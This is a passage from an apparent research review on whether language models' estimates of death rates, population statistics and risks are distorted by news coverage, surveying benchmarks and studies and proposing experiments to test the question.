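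Training a finished model further allows a larger dose of coverage. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes experiments that train a model on true and false versions of the same statements, with 10 to 100 percent of them false, and track which version the model comes to prefer. Murder stories, though, are mostly true and mislead only because there are so many of them. An experiment on hazards should therefore vary the number of accurate stories in the training text and compare the results with those from training on an equal amount of unrelated text.

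Invented hazards would give the most control. A researcher could make up four diseases in a fictional country, two that kill 100 people a year and two that kill 10,000. One disease in each pair would appear in 10 articles and the other in 1,000, and none of the articles would state the annual total. The model could not have memorized anything about these diseases or learned to associate them with dread. The result would show whether coverage can change an estimate, but not how much it has changed estimates for real hazards.

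### Comparing languages and countries

Asking about the same deaths in two languages keeps the true number fixed, while the coverage the model learned from may differ. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 in Hebrew and Arabic how many people had died in particular Israeli airstrikes, and in Turkish and Kurdish how many had died in particular Turkish ones. The estimates were about 34 percent lower in the attacker's language, give or take 11 points. Turkish has more speakers than Kurdish, but Hebrew has fewer than Arabic, so the number of speakers cannot explain both results.

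But the amount of coverage is only one possible explanation. For the Israeli strikes, the model's death tolls in both languages were higher than Arabic news reports gave for the same attacks. Steinert and Kazenwadel suspect that the model supplied figures from more famous attacks, or running totals for the whole conflict. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, though a simpler check on GPT-4 showed the same trend.

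A test of hazards could reduce these problems by comparing ratios. In each language, the tester would divide the model's estimate of US homicides by its estimate of US suicides, which would cancel out a general tendency to give lower numbers in one language. If homicide got ten times as much coverage as suicide in one language and equal coverage in the other, a *c* of 0.5 would make the first ratio about 3.2 times the second. The actual difference might be smaller, since a model can use what it learned in one language when answering in another.

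Comparing countries gives larger differences in coverage, but the true rates also differ. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared the number of English-language articles per conflict event in 22 countries, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Given only the country and the dates, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o forecast whether conflict deaths would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level. Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the least covered countries, and GPT-4o predicted none in all 120 cases from the most covered ones. Deaths rose that much in 25 percent of the cases from the least covered countries and 4 percent of those from the most covered.

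More coverage therefore went with less alarming forecasts. But articles per event is a poor measure of coverage for this purpose, because it is also high where there is little conflict. Belarus and Poland count as heavily covered partly because they had almost no conflict events. Ukraine had the most articles, about 1.1 million, but falls in the middle group because it also had the most events. A regression with separate terms for articles and events, as in the hazard regression, would show which of the two the forecasts varied with.

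### Before and after a surge of coverage

A sudden rise in coverage without a matching rise in deaths comes close to a natural experiment. The PIT-4B models, which Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, suit this design. The eight models are the same size and type, but each was trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. A tester could ask models trained on pages from before and after the Hamas attack of October 2023 how many Americans died from terrorism in 2015. The right answer stays the same, so a jump in the later model's estimate would be evidence that coverage affects the estimates.

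The tester would also need hazards whose coverage stayed steady, in case the later models gave higher estimates for everything. Su and colleagues used similar reasoning to check whether test questions had leaked into the web pages. They looked for a rise in the probability of the correct answers after each set of questions came out, and found none.

Pages collected in one year include many written earlier, so the models before and after a surge share much of their training text, which would shrink any difference between them. There is only one model for each year, and two models trained on the same text can give somewhat different answers. The result for a single surge could therefore be misleading, but a consistent shift across ten or more surges in coverage of different hazards would be hard to attribute to chance.

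## How well models know base rates

Several research groups have tested how well language models know population statistics. Some report that chatbots easily outperform people, while others find that a model's estimate is about as informative as five randomly chosen records. None of these groups measured news coverage, so their results can at most show whether models make the kind of errors that coverage would cause.

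### Ignorance and distortion

A model that doesn't know how many people a hazard kills may guess too high for some hazards and too low for others, regardless of how much news coverage they get. If news coverage had distorted its estimates, they would be too high for heavily covered hazards and too low for neglected ones.

| | Flood (heavy coverage) | Murder (heavy coverage) | Kidney disease (light coverage) | Falls (light coverage) |
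|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant model's estimate | 2,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Distorted model's estimate | 1,300 | 1,300 | 770 | 770 |

The ignorant model makes larger errors, but they are unrelated to media coverage. The distorted model's errors do follow coverage, yet it would score better on almost any test of accuracy. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has inherited media distortion. A tester also needs to know whether each estimate is too high or too low, which a regression on deaths and coverage takes into account.

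### Questions that people get wrong

The Swedish foundation Gapminder (2017) asked people in 14 rich countries 12 questions on basic facts about the world, each with three options. Random guessing would give an average of 4 correct answers, but people averaged 2.2. Fifteen percent got all 12 wrong, which would happen to fewer than 1 percent of random guessers. Ignorance alone can't explain this, so people must have held false beliefs about at least some of the questions. These beliefs could have come from news coverage, but also from facts that people learned at school decades ago and never updated.

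Gapminder later gave chatbots a longer test, the Artificial Worldview Benchmark. *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology*, by Zheng, Wollsén and Rosling, describes its 365 questions on global issues, mostly ones that people usually get wrong. Each question has a correct, a wrong and a very wrong option. The team wrote 108 versions of each question, for example asking for the answer in three clear steps or as text for a museum poster. Three AI models graded the answers, and a grade counted if at least two agreed. Unclear answers didn't count toward the score, so a chatbot could raise its score by answering hard questions evasively.

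The latest available results cover models from 2025 and earlier. *Analysis of Different LLMs (Large Language Models)*, a student's study of Gapminder's data, found that every model beat the 33 percent expected from chance and seemed to be right at least half the time. OpenAI's o3 did best. Newer models were not always better, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate than the older Sonnet 3.5. *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a teaching guide from the school WAB, says the chatbots tested in early 2025 far outperformed people but still repeated some misconceptions.

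Outperforming people on Gapminder's questions is less impressive than it sounds, because Gapminder chose questions that people usually get wrong. Even random guessing would beat the public on many of them. A fair comparison would also include questions that people usually get right.

Questions about disasters, violence and disease matter most for media distortion, but neither Gapminder nor the student analysis scores them separately. Gapminder's chart groups questions by the United Nations' development goals. Disease falls mostly under health and violence under peace and justice, while disasters have no separate goal. Even a score for each goal would mix heavily covered hazards with neglected ones. But Gapminder has published the results for every question, so a researcher could pick out the hazards and compare them.

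That researcher would also have to check whether the wrong options are above or below the correct answer. In Gapminder's own example, the question is what share of the world's waste North America generates, and the options are about 14, 28 and 42 percent. The correct answer is 14 percent, so a chatbot can only be wrong by guessing too high. If many questions offer only errors in the dramatic direction, a chatbot that guesses at random will seem to have a dramatic view of the world. Comparing how often the chatbot picks each wrong option would help a little, since random guesses should land on both equally often, while a strong distortion might favor the more extreme one.

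The kind of text requested can also change a model's answer. On the waste question, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro chose 14 percent when asked to explain its answer, but 42 percent when asked for a poster to attract people to an exhibition, even though the poster prompt told it to use the correct answer. The model may have produced a striking figure because text written to attract attention tends to contain them. This is a single example from an old model, but it is a reason to test hazard questions with prompts that ask for a headline or a news story as well as a plain answer.

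### Statistics that nobody has published

Gapminder's questions have well-known answers, many of them on its own website, so a model can answer them correctly from memory. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests how models estimate figures they are unlikely to have read. The researchers calculated 178 averages and proportions from three American databases on health, jobs and company finance. Most of these figures apply only to people or companies that meet up to three randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level.

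Renda and colleagues had each model give a probability distribution for the true figure instead of a single number. They compared the center of this distribution with an estimate based on a few records (five patients, for example) drawn at random from the right group. The table shows how often o4-mini, one of the best models tested, came closer to the truth than the sample did.

| Records in the sample | Health | Company finance | Jobs |
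|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 51% | 37% |
| 10 | 60% | 51% | 22% |
| 20 | 47% | 49% | 13% |
| 30 | 38% | 51% | 9% |

On health, the model's estimate was about as accurate as one from a sample of 10 to 20 people. On jobs, it was usually less accurate than one from a sample of five. Renda and colleagues put the overall value of the models' estimates at about five samples, because most models' average errors were no smaller than those of a five-record sample. A model can be more accurate than a sample in most comparisons and still have a large average error if a few of its estimates are far off.

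Five records are a reasonable standard for a quantity like weight. If adults' weights typically vary by 20 kilograms, the average of five people will typically be off by about 9 kilograms. The standard is far too easy for rare events, because Renda and colleagues started their sample estimates for proportions from the assumption that every value from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. If *k* of the five people have a condition, the estimate is (*k* + 1) ÷ 7. When the true rate is 1 percent, a sample of five will usually contain nobody with the condition, and the estimate will be 1 ÷ 7, or 14 percent.

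The problem would be much worse for causes of death. About 6 in 100,000 Americans die by homicide each year, but a sample of five would almost always put the rate at 14 percent. A model that estimated the rate at 10 percent would be more accurate than the sample. OpenEstimate includes no death counts, so this didn't affect its results, but anyone extending the method to hazards would need much larger samples.

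*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It asked the models to estimate 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs, and to give a range for each that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. The median error was about 23 percent of the true value for Opus 4.5 and 16 to 21 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, but roughly 80 percent or more for the smallest GPT-5 model. Letting models reason for longer made no consistent difference.

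The ranges were much too narrow, containing the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Someone who relied on such a range for a hazard would think the figure was much better established than it was, whether or not the news had influenced the estimate.

Web search didn't solve the problem either. In a small trial with 25 questions per dataset, searching improved only about 40 percent of estimates, and 25 percent of those for the American health survey. Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error more than doubled with search. Hobor and colleagues suspect that search results interfere with a model's existing knowledge. A search may also return a real statistic for the wrong group or year, especially when the question has several conditions.

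### Rates within the American population

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models know how traits vary across the American population. They built 169 tasks from ten sources, including the census, the FBI's arrest statistics, and surveys of health and drug use. Most of the models they tested were openly available and had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and they also ran some tasks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

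One task concerns marijuana use by age. The researchers asked "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and took the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as its estimate of the rate. They also asked for the rate directly, with answer options such as 0 to 5 percent. The best models scored far higher on the direct question.

| | Groups defined by one trait | Groups defined by two to five traits |
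|---|---|---|
| Best score from yes-or-no answers | 22 | 17 |
| Best score when asked for the rate | 41 | 33 |

A score of 100 means the model's estimates match the survey as closely as the survey's sample size allows, and 0 means they are no better than a crude guess. For yes-or-no traits in groups defined by several characteristics, the crude guess is 50 percent for everyone or a flat 0 or 100 percent, whichever is closer to the truth. If 20 percent of a group have tried a drug, for example, a guess of 0 percent is off by 20 points and a guess of 50 percent is off by 30, so a model scores 0 if it is off by 20 points or more. A model that estimates 30 percent is off by 10 points and scores 50.

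Most people in this group haven't tried the drug, so "no" is the best guess about each of them, but a model that always answers "no" scores 0. The low scores for yes-or-no answers are therefore weak evidence about what the models know, and the scores of 41 and 33 are more informative.

Those higher scores are still poor. Plečko and colleagues calculated the score for giving the national average for every group, such as the same diabetes rate for the young and the old. On the 63 tasks they used for the OpenAI models, this would earn 46 points. If they had set that score as zero, every model they tested would have scored close to 0, so a person who knew only the national averages would have done about as well as the models or better.

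The scoring also works poorly for rare events. If 1 percent of every group had some condition, the crude guess of 0 percent would miss by only 1 point. A model's nearest option is 0 to 5 percent, which the researchers count as 2.5 percent, so that answer misses by 1.5 points and scores 0. No available answer could score above 0 for a rate below 1.25 percent. Almost every cause of death is rarer than that in a given year, so this format would not work for them.

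Giving GPT-4.1 web access made no difference on 11 tasks where it had scored 0. Eight of these were about marijuana, which nearly half of Americans have tried. A flat guess of 50 percent is close to the truth for many groups and therefore hard to beat.

Arrest statistics were among the subjects on which the models scored highest, along with census data, college degrees and occupations. The arrest tasks covered the sex and race of people arrested for each type of crime, so they didn't test whether the models know how common crimes are. But the result is a counterexample to the idea that heavy news coverage of a subject necessarily leaves models with poor statistics about it. The FBI and the agencies that supplied the figures on degrees and occupations publish the exact tables that the researchers used. Plečko and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the benchmark's questions,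 but a model could have learned from the tables without seeing the questions.

### Why the scores differ so much

The models appear to know much more in Gapminder's test than in the other three, largely because the questions differed. The answers to Gapminder's questions appear in UN reports and popular books, and a chatbot only has to pick one of three widely spaced options. An exact rate for a small group may not appear anywhere in a model's training text.

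*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that publication matters, because it tests eight models on the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The questions cover population and health statistics, such as a country's fertility rate. The three models from 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, scored 66 to 79 percent on the British and American figures but only 28 or 29 percent on the Nigerian ones when asked in English. No model scored above 31 percent on Nigeria in any language.

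The questions were also available in four Nigerian languages, so the researchers could check whether errors came from the language or from missing knowledge. They came mostly from missing knowledge. Averaged over all eight models, scores in English were about 30 points lower on Nigerian questions than on American or British ones, while switching the Nigerian questions from English to Yorùbá lowered scores by 9 points.

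Claude Opus 5 had the same weakness on questions covering all 54 African countries. It answered 96 percent of the culture questions and 98 percent of the politics questions correctly, but only 26 percent of the statistics questions. The official figures are public, but people rarely repeat them in sentences. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models do poorly because the figures sit in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from ordinary prose.

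The difference between countries may be somewhat exaggerated. An AI research assistant collected the British and American answers before the question writers checked them, which could favor figures that are easy to find online. Of the 100 Nigerian questions, 81 came from a single 2024 survey, whose final report appeared in 2025, possibly too late for some models to have been trained on it. Afolabi and colleagues argue that timing doesn't explain the difference, because the models did no better on questions from Nigeria's 2006 census, but there were only three of those.

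NaijaFacts also has stricter grading. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the official figure apart from rounding, so an estimate 20 percent too high gets no credit. Opus 4.5's typical error in Hobor and colleagues' test was about that size. A model can therefore give useful estimates of many rates and still fail most of a test of exact figures.

These results suggest that a current model can probably recall the number of homicides in the United States but not in a Nigerian state, so news coverage could have more influence on its estimate for the Nigerian state. The low scores show how often models lack the official figure, but not what they base their estimates on instead.

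### Which way the errors run

The evidence is inconsistent on whether models tend to overestimate or underestimate. In OpenEstimate, every family of models tended to overestimate. The true figure should fall in the lowest quarter of a well-calibrated distribution 25 percent of the time, but it fell there more often in all three databases. Journalists write more about huge investments than small ones, so reporting bias could explain high estimates of company funding, but it less obviously explains high estimates of ordinary measurements like cholesterol.

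Hobor and colleagues found the opposite for proportions from the American health survey, where the models' median estimate was 18.0 percent and the median true value was 40.3 percent. Many of these questions concern common conditions and habits, such as whether someone has ever smoked 100 cigarettes. News outlets neglect smoking and chronic disease, so a coverage effect would lead models to underestimate how common they are. But compression would also produce underestimates for anything common, as would a general tendency to give low percentages when unsure.

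Estimates for rare conditions could help separate these explanations, since compression would make them too high and a tendency to give low percentages would make them too low. But Hobor and colleagues report only how often the models' estimates were closer to the true rate than a flat guess of 50 percent. They were closer 97.5 percent of the time for conditions affecting less than a fifth of people and 57.8 percent of the time for those affecting more than half. Much of that difference comes from using 50 percent as the comparison. If the true rate is 60 percent, only estimates between 50 and 70 percent are closer than the flat guess. If it is 10 percent, any estimate below 50 percent is closer, even one of 40 percent, which is four times the true rate.

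*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) describes 28,800 responses in which four models simulated people for mental health research. Taken together, the simulated people had more severe problems than real populations in every demographic group that the researchers could compare. Reporting bias is a natural explanation, because people whose mental health is written about are often unwell. The prompts may have had the same effect by making it clear that the subject was mental health. Either way, a model that invents too many ill people won't necessarily overestimate the rate of illness when asked for that rate.

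These errors don't show a consistent bias toward dramatic hazards. Their direction depends on the subject and the form of the question, and they mostly concern conditions that are about equally dramatic. Hobor and colleagues' design could be adapted to test for an effect of media coverage by replacing the health questions with questions about deaths in small regions from heavily and lightly covered causes.

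Plečko and colleagues also tested how training on stories affects models' estimates. They sampled people from the national drug survey and had a model write 2,500 short stories about them, so that drug use was as common in the stories as in the survey. They then trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on the stories and asked again for the rates. Scores rose on 6 of the 10 single-trait tasks for Llama and 3 of 10 for Mistral. Neither model improved on any of the 33 tasks with several traits. A second set of stories, based on a health survey, raised some scores and lowered others.

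If models easily turned stories about individuals into rates, this training should have helped more, so the result is some evidence against the idea that reading many murder stories leads directly to a high estimate of murders. However, 2,500 stories is tiny compared with the crime reporting in a large model's training text, and both models were small. The stories also gave the right proportions, so a test of media distortion would need a second set with wrong proportions, to see whether the models' estimates moved toward them.

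## Where model judgments follow text or human fears

Researchers can trace a model's errors to its training text only by comparing its answers with both that text and the true figures. A medical research team tried this for diseases in 2024.

### Diseases and demographic groups

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, studied The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text used to train several open models. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial or ethnic groups and for men, women and nonbinary people. They then measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups by the result. For 15 of the diseases, a federal health survey supplied the actual share of people with the disease in most of the groups.

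The researchers compared these rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of groups that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they agree on half of the pairs, as expected by chance.

The models' rankings had almost no relation to actual prevalence. Tau was near zero at every size for Pythia and Mamba, two model families trained only on The Pile. Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, which were trained on other data, did no better. Across all the models, languages and training methods tested, the median tau was −0.05 and the highest was 0.33, which means ordering about two in three pairs correctly.

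Pythia and Mamba usually matched the text slightly better than they matched actual prevalence. Indigenous people ranked second to last in The Pile for 86 of the 89 diseases, while the models ranked Hispanic people second to last for almost all of them. According to the paper's introduction, the models' scores align with the text whatever the models' size. The results section, however, describes the agreement on the top-ranked racial group as "generally poor" and reports that larger models followed the text's pattern for men and women less closely.

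Wording also complicates the results for race. A sentence about who patients "usually" are is about how many patients each group has, but Chen and colleagues compared it with rates. Suppose a disease affects 10 percent of 190 million white Americans and 15 percent of 3 million Indigenous Americans. The rate is higher among Indigenous people, but white patients outnumber Indigenous patients by about 42 to one, so "patients are usually white" is correct. White people were the group most often mentioned with 87 of the 89 diseases, which may partly reflect the size of the white population. A model that ranked white people first could be following the text, the number of patients or both.

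The results for men and women are more informative because the two groups are about equally numerous. The models also agreed most with the text on this comparison, which makes it the study's best evidence that mentions in text influence model judgments. But with only one pair per disease, a model that always named the same sex could score well or badly depending on which 15 diseases were on the list.

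Further training to make the models more useful or safer did not correct the rankings. Chen and colleagues compared several versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Training on example answers or on pairs of better and worse answers left the order of racial groups nearly unchanged. The chat version, which was trained on human feedback, and a version trained on more medical text changed more, but neither moved closer to actual prevalence. When tested in English, all the versions shifted toward women and away from Black people.

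The answers also varied with the language of the question, although it was always about America. Qwen 1.5 favored Asian people in Chinese and English, and Black people in Spanish and French. Prevalence in America doesn't depend on the language of the question, so these differences must come from the models or the translations.

Later studies confirm that medical models have demographic biases but do not show that the biases follow the number of mentions. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, three Chinese models wrote clinical cases for teaching. Men made up 79.2 percent of the hypertension patients in one model's cases, compared with 42.4 percent in national data. Both figures are shares of patients, so the comparison avoids the problem with rates.

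*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on 89 billion tokens of health care text with models trained on general web pages. The health care models recommended opioids too often for some groups, including American Indian patients, and too rarely for elderly people. The web models had different biases. This is good evidence that training text matters, but the biases also varied with the design of the model, often unpredictably.

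More mentions can also make a model more accurate. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, found that models handled clinical jargon better when it appeared more often in large training collections. They also found that a noticeable share of documents supported disputed medical claims, which models could then repeat. The content of documents about a disease may therefore matter more than their number.

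### Press freedom

If critical coverage makes models too negative, they should most underrate countries whose journalists can criticize freely. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, found a pattern that fits this idea. They asked six models to rate press freedom in 180 countries and compared the answers with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index, an expert assessment that scores countries from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free).

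Every model rated press freedom lower than the experts did in most countries, from 71 percent of countries for DeepSeek to 97 percent for ChatGPT. The gap was largest for countries with the freest press. For each model, Loaiza and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the model's error from a country's index score. The table uses those lines to estimate the typical error for a country with very little press freedom and one with a great deal.

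| Model | Typical error at an index score of 20 | Typical error at an index score of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −10 | −23 |
| Gemini | −5 | −28 |
| Qwen | −3 | −28 |
| Mistral | 0 | −23 |
| DeepSeek | +1 | −11 |
| Falcon | +8 | −40 |

Loaiza and colleagues believe this comes partly from the training text. In free countries, journalists can report violations of press freedom and criticize the government, so the text contains a lot of bad news about those countries. Authoritarian governments suppress such reports. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure coverage of any country, so their data cannot confirm it.

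Much the same pattern could arise if the models compressed their ratings into a narrower range than the experts used. For the six models together, ratings rose by only about 7.5 points for every 10-point rise in the experts' index, so the error became about 2.5 points more negative. A model that was somewhat harsh overall and avoided very high scores would behave this way even if it had read equally critical coverage of every country. Random errors in the index would also contribute, because a country that the experts scored too high would seem both freer and more underrated by the models.

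Critical coverage alone also can't easily explain how the models rated their home countries. ChatGPT and Gemini rated the United States about 8 and 10 points higher than their ratings of other countries would predict. American journalists write constantly about threats to the American press, much of it in English, so critical coverage should have lowered the American score. DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above the index, which fits a shortage of critical coverage. But Gemini and Falcon were unusually negative about China, so the shortage did not affect all models equally. Loaiza and colleagues suggest that both the training text and training on human feedback contribute to these home biases.

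The regression would be a better test if it included a count of critical articles about the press in each country. The study also used only one set of prompts and one index, and changing either could affect the size of the gap.

### Danger ratings and the words around a hazard

Psychologists use the psychometric approach to study how dangerous things seem to people. They ask people to rate many hazards on several scales, then look for a few dimensions that account for most of the differences in the ratings. Traditionally, they have found two: dread, which is high for hazards that seem deadly and hard to think about calmly, and unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that seem new or poorly understood.

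For *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024), Hussain, Mata and Wulff collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. People rated how risky or safe each one was, then answered nine psychometric questions about it, such as whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. A single dimension close to dread accounted for most of the variation in these answers and correlated at 0.82 with the risk ratings. Unfamiliarity did not form a clear second dimension.

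Hussain and colleagues then tried to predict the danger ratings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A computer learns them from text, giving similar lists to words that appear in similar sentences, such as "murder" and "stabbing." The researchers fitted a regression from these numbers to people's ratings for some of the hazards and tested it on the others. They also tried embeddings based on free association, where people name the words that come to mind when they see a cue.

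| Used to predict people's danger ratings | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Answers to the nine psychometric questions | 82% |
| Free associations | 75% |
| Text embeddings: GloVe | 72% |
| Text embeddings: Word2Vec | 72% |
| Text embeddings: BERT | 68% |
| Psychometric answers and free associations together | 91% |

The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia had earlier used Word2Vec in the same way on a smaller set of hazards. He too found that text predicted a considerable part of people's ratings, though usually less than the psychometric questions did.

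These results show that ordinary text contains a lot of information about what people fear. A language model trained on such text could presumably learn it and give danger ratings much like a person's. But the embeddings predicted ratings only through a regression fitted to people's answers. A different regression on the same embeddings might predict death rates instead, though the study did not test this.

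Also, a model that predicts people's fears isn't necessarily wrong about frequencies, because a danger rating doesn't measure deaths per year. Even the question about how fatal a hazard is concerns only what happens to the people it affects. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, yet it kills very few Americans. A model could correctly learn both that people find rabies terrifying and how many people it kills.

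Hussain and colleagues also compared the danger ratings with other properties of the words. The average absolute correlation was 0.40 for measures of emotion, such as fear and anger, and 0.26 for measures of how common or familiar a word is. If models resemble people in this respect, the tone of writing about a hazard may affect the models' danger ratings more than the amount of writing does. But these measures describe words in general, not news stories, and the correlations don't show what affects estimates of deaths.

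### Ratings above and below people's

If models simply absorbed the alarm in news stories, they should tend to rate dangers too high. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, models rated health and ethical risks far higher than people did, which fits this prediction. The ratings come from a standard questionnaire that asks how risky various ethical, financial, health, recreational and social activities are and whether the respondent would do them.

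The questionnaire does not compare the ratings with actual rates of harm, so it cannot show that the models were wrong. The benchmark counts higher perceived risk as more rational. The prompts told the models to act like survey participants, and a model might answer differently when a user asks about a real danger. Developers train chatbots to be careful about health and ethics, which could explain high ratings in those areas without any influence from the news. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

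Newer models rated risks lower than experts did in a study of computer security. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, asked 50 security professionals to rate risks from 0 to 10 in scenarios about how well an organization protects its systems. They gave the same scenarios to ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models' ratings were consistently lower across different kinds of scenario, and lower than those of both senior and less experienced professionals.

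Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimated the risks, but the study did not measure how often such organizations are attacked, so the comparison shows only that the models disagreed with the professionals. People who deal with break-ins for a living may overestimate how common they are, or may give high ratings because missing a threat would be worse for them than raising a false alarm. They may also use the scale differently from the models. A professional's 9 and a model's 7 for the same serious weakness might correspond to the same expected number of attacks.

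The two studies make it unlikely that models generally exaggerate danger. But they differ in too many ways to show that models overestimate health risks and underestimate security risks. One compared older models with human data from earlier research, while the other compared newer models with specialists. A fair comparison would ask the same models to estimate the yearly chance of defined harms of both kinds, such as a hospital stay and a stolen database.

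### Tests of the availability heuristic

CogBias, the benchmark from Huang and colleagues, does not measure availability, and this is included in the paper's list of limitations. The benchmark's classification of biases does include availability, in a family called information processing, along with the effects of wording, repetition and apparent patterns in random events. A benchmark that measured availability might test media influence more directly, since the Oregon researchers used availability to explain people's errors.

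Huang and colleagues used a test of answer order to represent the whole family. They had a model choose the better of two responses from AI assistants, then repeated the comparison with the responses in the opposite order. The choice depended on the order in 30 percent of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and 66 percent for Qwen2.5 72B. These effects are large, but they concern the position of an answer, and the test doesn't measure whether a model rates homicide as more common because it was trained on more text about it.

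Availability does appear in another part of the study, where Huang and colleagues added one of two short notes to each prompt. Both notes said that vivid, recent or emotional events are easier to recall, but one was meant to encourage reliance on ease of recall and the other to discourage it. A simple classifier identified which note was in the prompt from the models' internal activity with 98 percent accuracy.

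This is weak evidence that the models have an availability bias, because the classifier may only have detected the different wording. The note meant to encourage the bias also included a warning that such events "often feel more frequent or likely than they actually are". The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to reduce bias, and the score for this family improved by 28 percent. But they again measured the improvement on answer order, and random alterations worked almost as well.

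Other benchmarks do test availability, but they define it differently. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave 20 models 30,000 tests of 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. In their availability test, the model estimates a probability with and without a recent example in the prompt. For instance, the prompt might describe a manager judging how likely a new cleaning product is to succeed, with or without the news that a competitor's similar product has just done well.

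Changing the estimate could be sensible, because a competitor's success is some evidence that customers want the product. The test also uses one example that the model has just read, whereas media distortion would come from many articles in its training text. The test is more relevant to chatbots that search the web.

The rationality benchmark is the closest to the original experiments, with an availability task derived from Lichtenstein and colleagues' work. GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek V2.5 and two Qwen models were less prone than people to most of the decision biases tested, and the researchers do not list availability among the exceptions. This is weak evidence against the idea that models repeat the Oregon students' mistakes. But the researchers warn that the training text could have included such questionnaires.

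### Which findings involve coverage

Most of these studies compared models' answers only with those of people or experts, or with answers to another version of the same prompt. They did not measure how much text there is about each subject.

| Study | Amount of text about each subject | Standard for the models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Mentions of diseases near groups in The Pile | Actual prevalence, for 15 diseases |
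| Loaiza and colleagues | Not measured | Expert index |
| Hussain and colleagues | General word frequency only | People's danger ratings |
| *Rationality Check!*, risk ratings | Not measured | People's ratings |
| Pinto and colleagues | Not measured | Professionals' ratings |
| Huang and colleagues, answer order | Not measured | Same choice in either order |

Only Chen and colleagues measured both the text and the true rates. They counted mentions in a general collection that includes medical papers, not in the news, and studied which groups have a disease rather than how many people it kills. The low scores for press freedom and the high ratings of health risks show that models differ from the chosen standard, but without counts of news coverage, the news is only one of several possible reasons.

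## What happens when people ask a model about a risk

Suppose a traveler planning a 600-mile trip asks a chatbot whether it is safer to fly or drive. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* gives US death rates for 2023 of 0.003 per 100 million passenger miles by air and 0.53 in cars and trucks. Over 600 miles, the risk of death is about one in 56 million by air and one in 310,000 by road, so driving is nearly 180 times as deadly.

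These averages apply only if the traveler is taking an ordinary airline flight. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Fatality Rates by Mode* lists airlines separately from general aviation, which includes small private planes. As with terrorism, the rate for a single year can also be far from the long-run average.

A model can still mislead the traveler even if it can state both rates correctly. It might start with famous crashes and never mention a rate, describe the risk with a vague word, or adjust its answer to match the traveler's fear.

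### What the answer includes

People often get few numbers when they ask a chatbot about a risk. In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) had 300 people ask ChatGPT, Gemini or Le Chat about screening for breast or prostate cancer. Raters scored the answers against standards for health information, such as giving benefits and harms as numbers and stating which group the numbers describe. When people had no guidance, the answers they got scored about 17 percent of the maximum on one scale and 13 percent on another.

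The scores were low partly because participants asked about screening in general, while most points on the second scale depended on the benefits and harms of a particular test. But when the researchers wrote detailed prompts themselves, ChatGPT and Gemini still earned less than half of the maximum score. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

*Position* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test of two search tools, Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, on questions about complications of medical procedures. At most 5 percent of the answers mentioned that the complications were rare. Asking why something was dangerous, instead of why it was safe, also led the tools to retrieve sources that supported the question's premise. A traveler who asks "Why is flying dangerous?" could similarly get accurate accounts of crashes without learning how rare they are. Neither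 study tested whether the order of hazards or figures matters.

### Words for probability

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions of probability, such as "improbable" and "almost certain", and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave higher numbers than people did for words like "likely" and "unlikely".

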